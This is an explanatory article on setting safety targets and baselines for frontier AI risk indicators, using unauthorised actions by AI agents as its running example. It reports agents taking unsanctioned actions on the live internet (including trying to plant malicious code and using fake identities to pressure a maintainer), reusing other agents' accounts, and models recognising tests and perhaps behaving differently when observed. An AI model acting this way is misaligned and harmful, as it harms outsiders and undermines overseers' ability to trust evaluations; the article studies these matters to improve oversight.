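# Setting measurable safety targets for AI risk indicators without baseline data

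## What targets, baselines and AI risk indicators are

A safety target is a value that some measure of danger should reach, or stay below, by a stated date. Governments have long set such targets for road deaths, air quality and hospital infections, usually starting from records of past years. Governments and AI developers now face calls to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but they have few past records to work from. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests such models, began its evaluations only in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some of the gravest possible harms, there is no record at all. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and know how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum,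 an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cited the lack of historical data in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as one reason such limits are much harder to set for AI.

### The terms, and one example

Most of the vocabulary comes from public administration. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to show the state of something. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) says that an indicator is "always approximate only" and needs interpretation even when the measurement is accurate. *Results-Based Management tip sheet 3.2*, from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, says that an indicator should be neutral, with no direction or goal built into it, and should have a numerator and a denominator.

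Suppose a regulator wants to limit how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, take actions that nobody permitted. A natural indicator is the number of unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task. Wording the indicator as "fewer unauthorised actions" would break the rule of neutrality. Using the total number of unauthorised actions would also be misleading, because the total would rise whenever people used agents more, even if the agents behaved no worse. The table adds the other terms, with hypothetical figures.

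| Term | Meaning | In the agent-run example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A quantity that shows the state of something over repeated measurements | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs |
| Baseline | The measured starting value, or past record, for later comparison | 8 per 1,000 in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Target | A value to reach or keep by a stated date | At most 4 per 1,000 by the last quarter of 2028 |
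| Threshold | A value that triggers a stated action when the indicator crosses it | Above 12 per 1,000 in any quarter, the developer suspends the agent and investigates |
| Risk tolerance | The level of risk not to exceed, as a probability of a given harm per unit of time | At most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that agents cause damage above £100 million |

A reading of 6 at the end of 2028 would miss the target but not cross the threshold, so nobody would have to switch anything off. A baseline is also different from a benchmark, which in evaluation work is a reference point from comparable organisations and in AI usually means a standard set of test tasks.

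Risk tolerance differs from the other terms because it is expressed as harm. Someone has to work out how a given rate of unauthorised actions translates into a chance of £100 million in damage before the tolerance can be applied to the indicator. Risk tolerance also rests more on a value judgement than on data, so a society can decide what chance of disaster it will accept before anyone has measured anything. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) pointed out a drawback of this freedom in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's first safety policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and she found no rigorous justification for drawing the line there, so a company with an interest in lighter rules could argue for a higher one.

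### Four kinds of AI risk indicator

Nobody can observe AI risk directly, and Kasirzadeh treats it as a hidden quantity that people infer from observations such as test results. An indicator therefore has to be valid, meaning that it tracks the risk it stands for, and reliable, meaning that different people applying it get the same answer. The indicators available for frontier AI fall into four kinds: capabilities, behaviour in tests, incidents in use, and the strength of safeguards.

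Capability indicators measure what models can do, such as the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks they complete. AISI found that this share rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of its first public analysis of trends. Most AI companies' safety policies rely on capability scores because they are easier to obtain than estimates of risk. However, the scores are only loosely linked to harm, since a model that can find software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

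Behaviour indicators record what models do in tests without being asked. In a real counterpart to the agent-run example, AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks in July 2026, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

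Even this small dataset yields several different rates. Nineteen actions in 122 runs is 156 per 1,000. Counting affected runs instead of actions gives 82 per 1,000. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, or 395 per 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. None of these figures is a baseline for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most that the models could do. AISI cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

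Incident indicators count unwanted events that occur when people use AI systems. The closest thing to one for AI agents is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It held 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, but only some of them come from real use. METR found 18 in its own evaluations, took 24 from public documents and received 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that discloses more will appear more often. An incident rate cannot be calculated because the list doesn't include the total number of runs. METR also cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

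Counts of this kind can also reward people for not looking for problems. *Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), the report of a Royal Statistical Society working party on British public services, gives the example of prisons. If officials judge a prison by the number of proven assaults between prisoners, the prison can improve its figure by investigating fewer assaults.

Safeguard indicators measure how well the controls around a model work. One candidate is the time between an unauthorised action and its detection. In the AISI case, the behaviour began on 25 July and unusual network traffic set off an alert on the morning of 28 July, so detection took up to three days. Staff then contained the behaviour within about an hour by stopping every run. A single episode is weak evidence of how long detection or containment would take next time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management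 Framework* (2025) calls measures of this sort key control indicators, and measures of the risk itself key risk indicators.

### How a baseline can be missing

Baseline data is often missing because nobody collected it. Behaviour, incident and safeguard indicators are most affected, since each depends on someone watching for events that until recently seemed unlikely. AISI noticed the July actions through its general security monitoring and had no tool for watching the agents as they worked. It is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Such an audit might recover part of the record, but it can recover little about agents in commercial use unless developers also disclose how many runs took place.

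The event may also never have happened, as with the gravest incidents. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from how frequently components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), described AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative, with many of the existing numbers based on expert consultation. It also said that chemical, biological and cyber attacks have historical precedents, while harm from AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions has none.

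In aid work, a baseline of zero can be exact. USAID's *Performance Indicator Baselines* (2021), guidance from what was then the US foreign aid agency, gives the example of the number of women a training programme has trained before it starts. Zero disasters in a few years of frontier AI is much weaker information, because the underlying rate could still be well above zero. AISI saw no misbehaviour in the 44 runs of its test, but agents that misbehave in one run out of 50 would still produce that result about 41% of the time if the runs were independent.

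In other cases a record exists, but the test or the reporting rule has changed, so old and new values are no longer comparable. USAID distinguishes small changes from fundamental ones. An agency that surveys women-owned businesses can enlarge its sample and keep its baseline, but it probably needs a new baseline if it switches to official registration data. Bird and colleagues found that ambulance services timed their responses from different moments (the call, the answer or the dispatch) and in some cases appear to have moved the starting point to improve their figures.

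Evaluators keep revising their tests, so capability and behaviour indicators can change even when the models don't. AISI, for example, is tightening internet access in its simulated networks and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Both precautions are sensible, but they mean that a lower count next year might reflect a more restricted network rather than better-behaved models. Incident counts have the same weakness when a law or company policy changes what people must report.

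The remaining difficulty is that the thing being measured can change faster than a record of it builds up. This problem is most acute for capability indicators. AISI reported that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in one year and by more than 22 in three. A three-year series is short by the standards of public administration, but the models at its start would have little in common with those at its end. Safeguard indicators are affected too, because a control that contained last year's models may not contain this year's. AISI said it had judged open internet access an acceptable trade-off with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

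AI developers have tried two ways around this problem for baselines of risk, as opposed to single indicators. The Frontier Model Forum considers both imperfect. One is to compare risk against a fixed date, such as 2023, even as conditions change. The other is to assess how much risk a new model adds to what is already available. This keeps the comparison current but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk without crossing a limit, and the total grows considerably.

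The agent-run indicator has three of these four defects. Hardly anyone has counted unauthorised actions against a known number of runs, the tests are changing, and the agents of 2028 will be different models from those of 2026. The remaining defect, that the event has never happened, does not apply because agents have already taken unauthorised actions.

### What a baseline does for a target-setter

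A baseline normally shows an indicator's current level, its usual variation, and how fast it can feasibly change. Without a baseline, each of these has to come from another source.

How much change a target requires depends on the starting level. A target of four unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs requires no improvement from agents that already average 3, but a drastic cut from agents that average 156. Bird and colleagues considered it unrigorous to set a target for change without documenting the starting level, its precision and the period it covers.

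Normal variation can make an indicator meet its target or trigger a suspension even when nothing important has happened. Suppose the true rate stays at 8 per 1,000 and a regulator examines 1,000 runs every quarter. If the actions occur independently, the count will fall between 3 and 14 in about 97% of quarters by chance alone. Roughly one quarter in ten will show 4 or fewer, which meets the target without any improvement, and about one in sixteen will show more than 12, which triggers a suspension without any deterioration. Real counts would probably vary more, because the actions may not be independent. In AISI's test, most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

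Larger samples make changes easier to detect, but the sample size needed depends on the size of the change. Bird and colleagues worked through the example of random drug tests in prisons. A service that carries out 60,000 tests a year can easily detect a fall in positive results from 5% to 4.5%. One that carries out 6,000 has only a 50–60% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 13.5% between one year and the next.

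Pace is the hardest of the three to get from a single starting value because it takes a series of earlier values, which USAID calls a baseline trend. Global Affairs Canada illustrates the risk of setting a target without one. In an imaginary school district, 40% of girls passed a mathematics test in 2010, and the target for 2015 was 70%. In 2013, 50% passed, so the pass rate would have to rise three times as fast in the last two years as in the first three. Scores from before 2010 might have shown that the target was too ambitious.

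No such series exists for AI agents. Tighter network controls might halve their rate of unauthorised actions within weeks, and the next model might then double it. A regulator who sets a target of "from 8 to 4 by the end of 2028" has to justify that date with evidence other than agents' past rates.

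## Deciding whether to set a number yet, and what form it should take

A government without data on past rates can still choose how firmly to commit, from promising to collect data to setting a numerical target enforced by penalties. The table shows five levels of commitment for the agent-run indicator, with hypothetical dates and figures.

| Form | What a regulator might announce |
|---|---|
| Data first | Developers count runs and unauthorised actions from January 2027 and publish four quarters of results by March 2028 |
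| Target for actions or coverage | By the end of 2027, developers keep checkable logs of 95% of agent runs |
| Directional target | The rate in the last quarter of 2028 is lower than in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Provisional target | The rate is at most 4 per 1,000 by the last quarter of 2028, and an outside panel reviews that figure in March 2028 under published rules |
| Binding number | The rate is at most 4 per 1,000 by the last quarter of 2028, and developers that exceed it pay a fine |

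Governments have recently faced the same choice over climate adaptation, where risks also change while officials are still collecting data on them. The Scottish Government tracks how well the country is preparing for floods, heat and drought but has no quantified targets, and the UK's Climate Change Committee has urged it to set some. To find out what had worked elsewhere, Lonsdale, Thomas and Brooks (2026), in *International review of setting and monitoring climate change adaptation targets*, examined 75 publications and the adaptation plans of 22 countries and nine cities or regions. They interviewed policymakers and experts in seven jurisdictions, then anonymously surveyed a Scottish panel of about 30 people, mostly in the Scottish Government, in two rounds that drew 11 and 13 replies. The review is useful evidence of what governments do and what officials find workable, but only weak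 evidence that any form of target reduces harm, because it did not measure that.

Only eight of the 22 countries had any quantified adaptation target with a date.

### Collecting data first

The smallest commitment is to measure the indicator for a fixed period before choosing a number. GovEx, a centre at Johns Hopkins University that advises city governments, puts measures without a baseline under "uncertainty" in *Five Categories of Performance Targets*. For these measures, GovEx's *Category One* suggests using a proxy, borrowing figures from another city, consulting an outside expert, or asking the city's own managers and frontline staff for an informed guess. It also allows a city to wait for data, as long as it doesn't wait too long.

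GovEx warns that people often use "baselining" as a delaying tactic. A city that waits should therefore publish a schedule for collecting each piece of data, and decide how to analyse the results before they arrive. For AI agents, developers would have to agree in advance on what counts as a run and as an unauthorised action. Otherwise the figures from four quarters of counting might not be comparable.

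Delaying the target gives the regulator a starting value based on observation and some idea of how much it varies. But a lack of data is only one reason people are uncertain, and GovEx tells cities not to confuse reluctance to set a target with inability to set one. Managers may also resist a target because they don't control the result or because missing it would have political or legal consequences, and another year of data collection won't change either of those.

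Waiting is riskier for AI than for most city services. At the pace AISI has reported in some areas, capabilities would almost triple during a year of data collection. By the time developers published the results, many of the agents studied might be out of use, and their successors would have been running without any limit.

### Targets for actions and coverage

A government can set targets for what people must do about a risk before it can say how far the risk should fall. Lonsdale and colleagues distinguish targets for capacity (the share of organisations that consider climate risk in their planning), output (kilometres of drainage upgraded), outcome (the share of properties at high risk of flooding) and impact (deaths from heat). Governments most often set numerical targets for outputs, because officials control them directly and can count them easily.

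A target for log coverage is an output target. It needs a definition of an adequate log and someone to check that the logs exist. It would supply the total number of runs, which METR's list of incidents lacks, and so make a baseline possible later. But developers could meet a 95% target without ever reading the logs, even while their agents got worse. They could also leave their riskiest uses in the unlogged 5%.

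Better monitoring also distorts the reported rate for a while. Suppose agents take 8 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs throughout, and monitoring catches half of them at first and 90% a year later. The reported rate would rise from 4 to 7.2 even though the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. A regulator should therefore get most of the monitoring in place before judging anyone by the rate.

Lonsdale and colleagues recommend a layered design to stop activity from becoming an end in itself. A long-term outcome gives the purpose, and near-term delivery targets make somebody responsible now. Their panel preferred to add medium-term milestones only once data could support them, and one member advised, "don't pretend to know what you don't know." The design starts with a few high-value targets and grows as monitoring improves, partly because a complicated system would overwhelm the organisations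 that have to report. For AI agents, this might mean a long-term aim that agents do no serious harm to outsiders, a logging target for 2027, and no medium-term figure yet.

Where evidence is incomplete, the review accepts proxies, provisional indicators and structured qualitative judgements, provided the government is open about how it uses them. Austria has no formal numerical targets for adaptation and relies heavily on such judgements. Experts in workshops rate progress across 14 policy areas on a set scale. Similar panels could review samples of agent logs before anyone trusts the counts, although two panels might rate the same logs differently.

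### Directional targets

A directional target requires improvement on a starting value but does not set the amount. England's legal target for species extinction takes this form, and so do some of Germany's targets for climate adaptation. The regulator needs one trustworthy starting value and a consistent method of measurement, but does not have to guess how fast the indicator can improve.

The drawback of a directional target is that a trivial improvement or luck can meet it. If the true rate stayed at 8 per 1,000 and a regulator compared two quarters of 1,000 runs each, the later quarter would look better about 45% of the time. To rule out luck at the usual 5% level, the count would have to drop from 8 to 1. With 50,000 runs a quarter, a fall of about 12% would be enough. A directional target for a rare event should therefore specify a sample size and how large a fall counts as real.

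The rate of unauthorised actions can also fall while the total number rises. If the rate halves while people run three times as many agents, the total rises by half. Austrian officials described a similar difficulty in setting a target for deaths from heat. As more people are exposed to extreme heat, it is unclear whether a target should reduce total deaths or only slow their increase, and which year should be the baseline. The officials feared that setting a number would make them appear more certain than they were.

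German ministries adopted several climate adaptation targets before suitable indicators existed and then commissioned research to fill the gaps, according to Lonsdale and colleagues. The Environment Ministry's *German Strategy for Adaptation to Climate Change* contains 33 targets and 45 sub-targets, most of them for 2030. The law required measurable targets, but ministries could meet that requirement with either a number or a direction of change. The government wanted to make progress visible and be able to adjust its approach later, as Clean Energy Wire reported in *German government approves climate adaptation strategy*. It revises the strategy every four years, and ministries that miss a target face no penalty but have to explain why and propose further action.

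Germany's experience shows that a government can start without complete data if it has a fixed date for improving its targets. The cabinet adopted the strategy only in December 2024 and the first four-year revision has not happened yet, so it is still unknown whether the vaguer targets will become more precise.

### Provisional and binding numbers

A provisional target is a number published with a date and a rule for revising it once data exist. The first figure needs a defensible source, such as a comparable case, a projection or expert judgement. A provisional target gives developers something definite to plan for and exposes the regulator's assumptions to criticism. It can fail if it is revised whenever somebody misses it, or if it is never revised. Lonsdale and colleagues found that long-term targets commonly go unrevised because governments fear that a revision will look like an admission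 of failure.

Breaching a binding number has consequences, so the regulator must be able to tell a real breach from chance or a change in measurement. The Netherlands has such a number for floods. By 2050, nobody living behind a primary flood defence should face an annual risk of death from flooding above 1 in 100,000. The Dutch did not need a long record of flood deaths to set it, but they had established engineering standards, routine monitoring and a programme that spends about €1 billion a year. They have set few numbers in other areas of climate adaptation, such as heat, where they have no comparable standards and agree less on what risk is acceptable.

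Conditions also favour setting a target for a cyber security indicator that the UK government publishes. A central service scans 6,000 public bodies, alerts them to weaknesses and follows each case until they fix it. The February 2026 press release *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reported that the median time to fix weaknesses in the domain name system, which directs users to websites, had fallen from 50 days to 8. This indicator has a baseline, and public bodies can improve it by acting on the alerts. The service also handles about 400 confirmed weaknesses of all kinds a month, enough to reduce the effect of chance on the figures. The government could set public bodies a binding target, say a median of 10 days, without much guesswork.

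Even so, the wording of such a target would matter. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the fall from 50 days to eight for identified weaknesses in general. But for weaknesses outside the domain name system, the median fell only from 53 days to 32. A binding target in his words would require repairs that typically take 32 days to be done in eight. The figures also count from when the service sends an alert, so they leave out any time before detection, and a median shows little about the slowest cases. The government attributes the improvement to the monitoring service, so it is not evidence that targets work.

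The rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents has none of these advantages. It has no baseline in ordinary use, and its future level depends on models that developers have not yet built and can only partly control. The most serious cases are those in which people lose control of an AI system, and the House of Lords Library describes high uncertainty about their likelihood, form and timing.

### Whether an early number helps or harms

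Critics of setting numbers early object first to false precision. A limit of 4 per 1,000 can look as if it is based on evidence even if an official chose it by halving a guess. Members of the Scottish panel warned that precise targets without adequate evidence could mislead people about performance.

A bad figure can also influence later ones, because people tend to adjust too little from the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a regulator took the 156 actions per 1,000 runs from AISI's July test as its starting value and demanded a 50% cut. The target would be 78, almost ten times the hypothetical rate of 8 in ordinary use, and later negotiations might start from 78. In *The SDGs* (2015), an article on the United Nations' development goals, Zach Christensen similarly argued that a poor baseline may be worse than no data, because it can give a false impression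 of progress or failure.

Another risk of setting a number early is being blamed for missing what was only a guess. In 2022 the UK government set a target for every government organisation to be resilient to known weaknesses and methods of attack by 2030. It now considers that "not achievable" and has replaced it with a phased plan, according to HTN's *Government launches cyber action plan and 210 million investment* (2026). The first phase, to April 2027, concentrates on accountability, central services and clear targets. The original target covered every organisation and a very broad outcome, so its failure is a better argument against targets of that kind than against numbers in general.

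The environmental economist David Pannell argued in *Setting policy targets* (2007) that unrealistic targets are more likely to make people cynical than to stretch them. The Australian government had required regional bodies to set "aspirational" targets for land and water, and he judged that few had a sound analysis behind them. He thought this had encouraged the bodies to monitor their activities instead of their results. He proposed setting targets last. Planners would estimate the cost and likely result of each possible investment, choose the best set for the budget, and adopt the expected results as their targets. This works where planners can predict what an investment will achieve. To do the same for AI agents, a regulator would need to know how much each safeguard reduces unauthorised actions, which is one of the things early data collection is meant to show.

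The main reply is that nobody develops the measure without a target. A correspondent quoted by Pannell had often seen data collection and other preparatory work become a comfortable end in itself, and wanted at least a broad goal at the start to decide which data to collect. GovEx adds that a target often brings the first serious argument about how to calculate a measure, because people realise what they will have to answer for. According to Lonsdale and colleagues, Canada adopted adaptation targets partly to encourage work on how to measure them.

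The evidence for this reply is mixed. Germany did commission research after setting its targets, but in the literature that Lonsdale and colleagues reviewed, many governments adopted targets and postponed the measurement, which weakened accountability. Christensen argued that the Millennium Development Goals showed that countries can make progress without good baselines. Yet by his own figures, only 14% of developing countries had the two measurements needed to show any change in maternal mortality, and 52% had them for extreme poverty.

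Setting a numerical target, then, does not reliably lead people to collect the data needed to judge it. If the purpose of an early target is to get measurement systems built, a deadline for reaching a given level of measurement coverage does that more directly and is less likely to anchor people on a bad figure. A provisional number is worth setting when developers need to know roughly how safe their agents must be in order to design them, or when further delay would leave a serious risk without any limit.

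### Rules to write down in advance

A regulator that sets a provisional number should publish the rules for changing it before anyone has a result to defend, because the number is only as credible as those rules.

The rules should begin with a review date. GovEx advises against changing a target during the period it covers and suggests revisiting it the next year. The Scottish panel favoured fixed reviews, fearing that constant updating would undermine confidence and that reviews triggered by new evidence would be easy to ignore. Lonsdale and colleagues recommend a five-year cycle, with earlier revision only under strict criteria set in advance. A fixed date makes sense for AI too, but five years is too long, because at AISI's fastest reported pace capabilities would double more than seven times in that period. An annual review would fit better, with an earlier one if an incident exceeds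 a stated level of damage.

The rules should also specify what evidence permits a change to the target. Panel members distinguished changing the target from changing how an organisation pursues it, which the organisation can do at any time. Some also rejected poor performance and lack of money as reasons for a weaker target. New knowledge about the starting value is a better reason, but how to use it depends on why the regulator chose the target. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 4 on the assumption that the rate is 8, then finds from the first year of logs that the rate is 20. If it chose 4 because halving the rate seemed feasible, revising the limit to 10 would be consistent with that reasoning. If it chose 4 because a higher rate would exceed its risk tolerance, the limit should stay at 4, because finding that the agents are worse than assumed doesn't justify accepting more harm. The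 regulator therefore has to record its reasoning when it publishes the number.

Someone also has to decide whether to set a number and what form it should take. The Scottish panel wanted ministers to take responsibility for the targets, and some members asked for independent checks and published reasons for any change. AI developers hold most of the data and benefit most from a looser limit, so they should supply evidence but leave the decision to others.

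It is less clear whether loosening a target should need more justification than tightening it. Several panel members opposed any downward revision. Safety targets give a further reason to make loosening harder, because a limit that is too strict mostly causes delay, while one that is too loose can allow irreversible damage. Some AI developers have already loosened published commitments, which strengthens the case for outside scrutiny. But if a target is nearly impossible to loosen, developers have a strong reason to demand an easy one at the start. Canadian departments, for example, avoided targets they had no secured budget to meet. Automatically tightening targets after every good year would also discourage developers from exceeding them, since doing so would make the next target harder.

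A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator tighten a limit at any scheduled review, but loosen it only if an independent reviewer agrees that new measurements justify it. The original figure should stay on the record. Pannell's correspondent described an Australian river catchment where a feasibility study showed that the first conservation goal could not be met. The planners adopted a more modest working goal but kept the original to return to if circumstances allowed.

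### Choosing a form for the agent-run indicator

For unauthorised actions by AI agents, the best starting point is a coverage target combined with a baseline period that ends on a fixed date. A directional target could follow once monitoring is stable, and a provisional number after the first four quarters of data. If regulators judge the risk too serious to wait, they could publish the provisional number earlier and state its assumptions.

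The UK government has announced part of what this would require. It plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of Manifold Security, told the magazine that the scheme's success will depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident, and that it must come with monitoring of agents as they run. Developers would also have to disclose their total number of runs.

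A binding number could be set sooner for a different indicator, the time from an alert to the containment of an agent. Like the repair time for public websites, it starts from a recorded event and is largely under the control of the people responding. Developers could also establish a baseline through drills, without waiting for real incidents. In July, AISI's staff took about an hour to contain an agent after an alert. However, a limit on containment time would not cover the period before the alert, which in that case lasted up to three days.

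## Finding a starting value when there is no history

A regulator with no past data on unauthorised actions can look for a starting value in four ways. It can measure the rate now, rerun older models to rebuild the missing record, use people who do the same work as a comparison, or measure only the change that AI makes. All four depend on someone supplying data. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, advises governments in its *Manual on Monitoring Implementation of Regional and National Aviation Safety Plans* (2026) to check that data is available before they publish an indicator, scoring each dataset from 1 (unavailable) to 3 (fully available). Its example is airlines' flight data, which regulators may struggle to get because it is proprietary. AI developers' logs are also proprietary, so regulators may have the same difficulty getting them.

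### Measuring the rate now

Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no unauthorised actions. The true rate could still be above zero, so the test can only put an upper limit on it.

To find that limit, assume that every run has the same probability p of an unauthorised action and that no run affects another. The chance that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

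(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. The 44 clean runs in AISI's July test give a much higher limit, about 7%.

The formula also gives the number of runs needed for a given limit. Any failure during the test raises that number, as the rounded figures in the table show.

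| Limit to support at 95% confidence | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 | 750 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

Existing tests are far too small for the lower rows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts. The largest had 2,100 items, enough to support a limit of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

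Using the upper bound itself as a baseline would be a mistake. A developer with 100 clean runs could report 3%, then do 1,000 clean runs and report 0.3%, which would look like a tenfold improvement even though the agent hadn't changed. Drug companies face a similar problem, because regulatory guidance tells them to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

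Once incidents occur, the regulator has to tell a real change from chance. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents in one quarter and 5 in the next, over the same number of runs. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either quarter, like a coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is about 15%, so this drop is weak evidence of improvement. The second quarter would need 3 or fewer incidents to bring the probability below 5%. The same proportional drop is convincing when the counts are larger, because a fall from 100 to 50 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

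### Linked runs and unrealistic tests

All these calculations assume independent runs, but evaluators often run the same task many times. If an agent behaves well on a task once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. A ρ of 0 means the runs are unrelated, and 1 means they always give the same result.

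*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated attempts at coding tasks. If unauthorised actions were as strongly correlated and a developer ran each of 100 tasks ten times, the 1,000 runs would be worth only about 105 to 158 independent ones. The upper bound would then rise from 0.3% to between 1.9% and 2.9%. The correction is approximate, as Kaur points out, but it shows that a developer should spend its budget on more tasks before more repeats.

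Runs can also affect each other directly, as when agents in AISI's July test reused an earlier agent's accounts. Kaur makes a similar point about human testers. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has done only one trial.

It also matters whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. Evaluators often split a dangerous task into steps and test each step from a prepared starting point, because agents rarely complete the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through a task with four steps and ten failed attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, an agent could make at least 169 attempts in use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. A regulator reading a test report with no successes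 would need to know whether the agent in use keeps its progress.

The gap between the test and ordinary use can be even larger. Kaur notes that a clean test puts no limit on the rate in ordinary use unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. For example, an agent might misbehave only when it can make payments, and the test might not include a payment system.

Unlike engines and drugs, AI models can often recognise a test, which adds a complication. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests and about 5% of real conversations.

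A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated could bias a measured rate in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to the July incident, used simulated environments and considered both possibilities. A model that thinks its environment is fake may misbehave more freely, which would make the rate too high. One that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the rate too low. The models' written reasoning often described the services as real in one place and simulated in another, so no simple adjustment can correct the rate.

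Evaluators can at least check for signs that a test result is unreliable. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI took tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and reran them in a test environment. This helps show whether the task or the test setup makes a model suspect it is being tested. Kaur recommends running the test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If the test fails to detect the ability in that model, a clean result for a new model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

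A test can also miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to put an upper bound on the chance of meeting a new type of failure, and tries it on 5,001 recorded agent sessions. The bound stays valid even if evaluators check it repeatedly as results arrive. But it applies only to sessions like those already collected, so it doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic tests.

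### From a short record to an alert

After a few periods of measurement, a regulator can set an alert at a level that would be unusual given the record so far. The standard method in aviation, described in ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, sets alert levels at one, two and three standard deviations above the average of the previous period's data. The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around their average. In ICAO's example, the yearly rates are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3 and each value lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the alert levels for the next year are 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

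In an ICAO presentation, *Safety Performance Measurement*, an alert occurs when one value is above the highest of these levels, two in a row are above the middle level, or three in a row are above the lowest. A smaller rise therefore counts only if it persists. In ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)*, an alert only prompts managers to investigate and decide whether to act, so it is milder than the suspension threshold in the agent-run example.

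The method needs data from an earlier period to calculate the average and standard deviation, and four quarters are barely enough. Suppose the true rate is 8 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs, and the first four quarters, with 1,000 runs each, have 8, 5, 11 and 8. The highest alert level would be 14.4. If the counts were 7, 8, 9 and 8 instead, the average would be the same but the highest alert level would be only 10.1. Later counts would then exceed it by chance alone in about 18% of quarters.

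For small counts, Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* offers a method that needs only the average. It uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how much the count of independent events varies by chance, and sets the alert at a cumulative probability of 95%. With an average of 8 actions a quarter, the alert level would be 13. This avoids estimating the spread from four values, but still requires a source for the average. Transport Canada's example uses 21 months of experience to set an alert for three months.

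Neither method can show whether the usual level is acceptable. An erratic year also loosens the next year's alerts, because a wider spread raises every alert level. ICAO cautions that such alerts suit technical systems that produce large amounts of data, such as aircraft engines, better than systems that involve people. AI agents also produce plenty of data, but a developer may replace the model behind them several times a year. Alert levels based on the old model's record would still help show whether the new model is worse, but they would not describe the new model's normal variation.

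### Rebuilding the past

A developer that has kept an old AI model can run it on a test written today to see how it would have scored. Few other industries can do this. Road safety researchers, for example, can't retest the drivers of 1990 to calculate a new crash statistic for that year. METR tests older models this way to track the length of tasks that successive models can complete.

Williams and colleagues published an example for misbehaviour. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had a different model write the next reply. They used automated graders to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They made predictions for GPT-5.4 without looking at its real results, and applied the method in hindsight to three earlier releases. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

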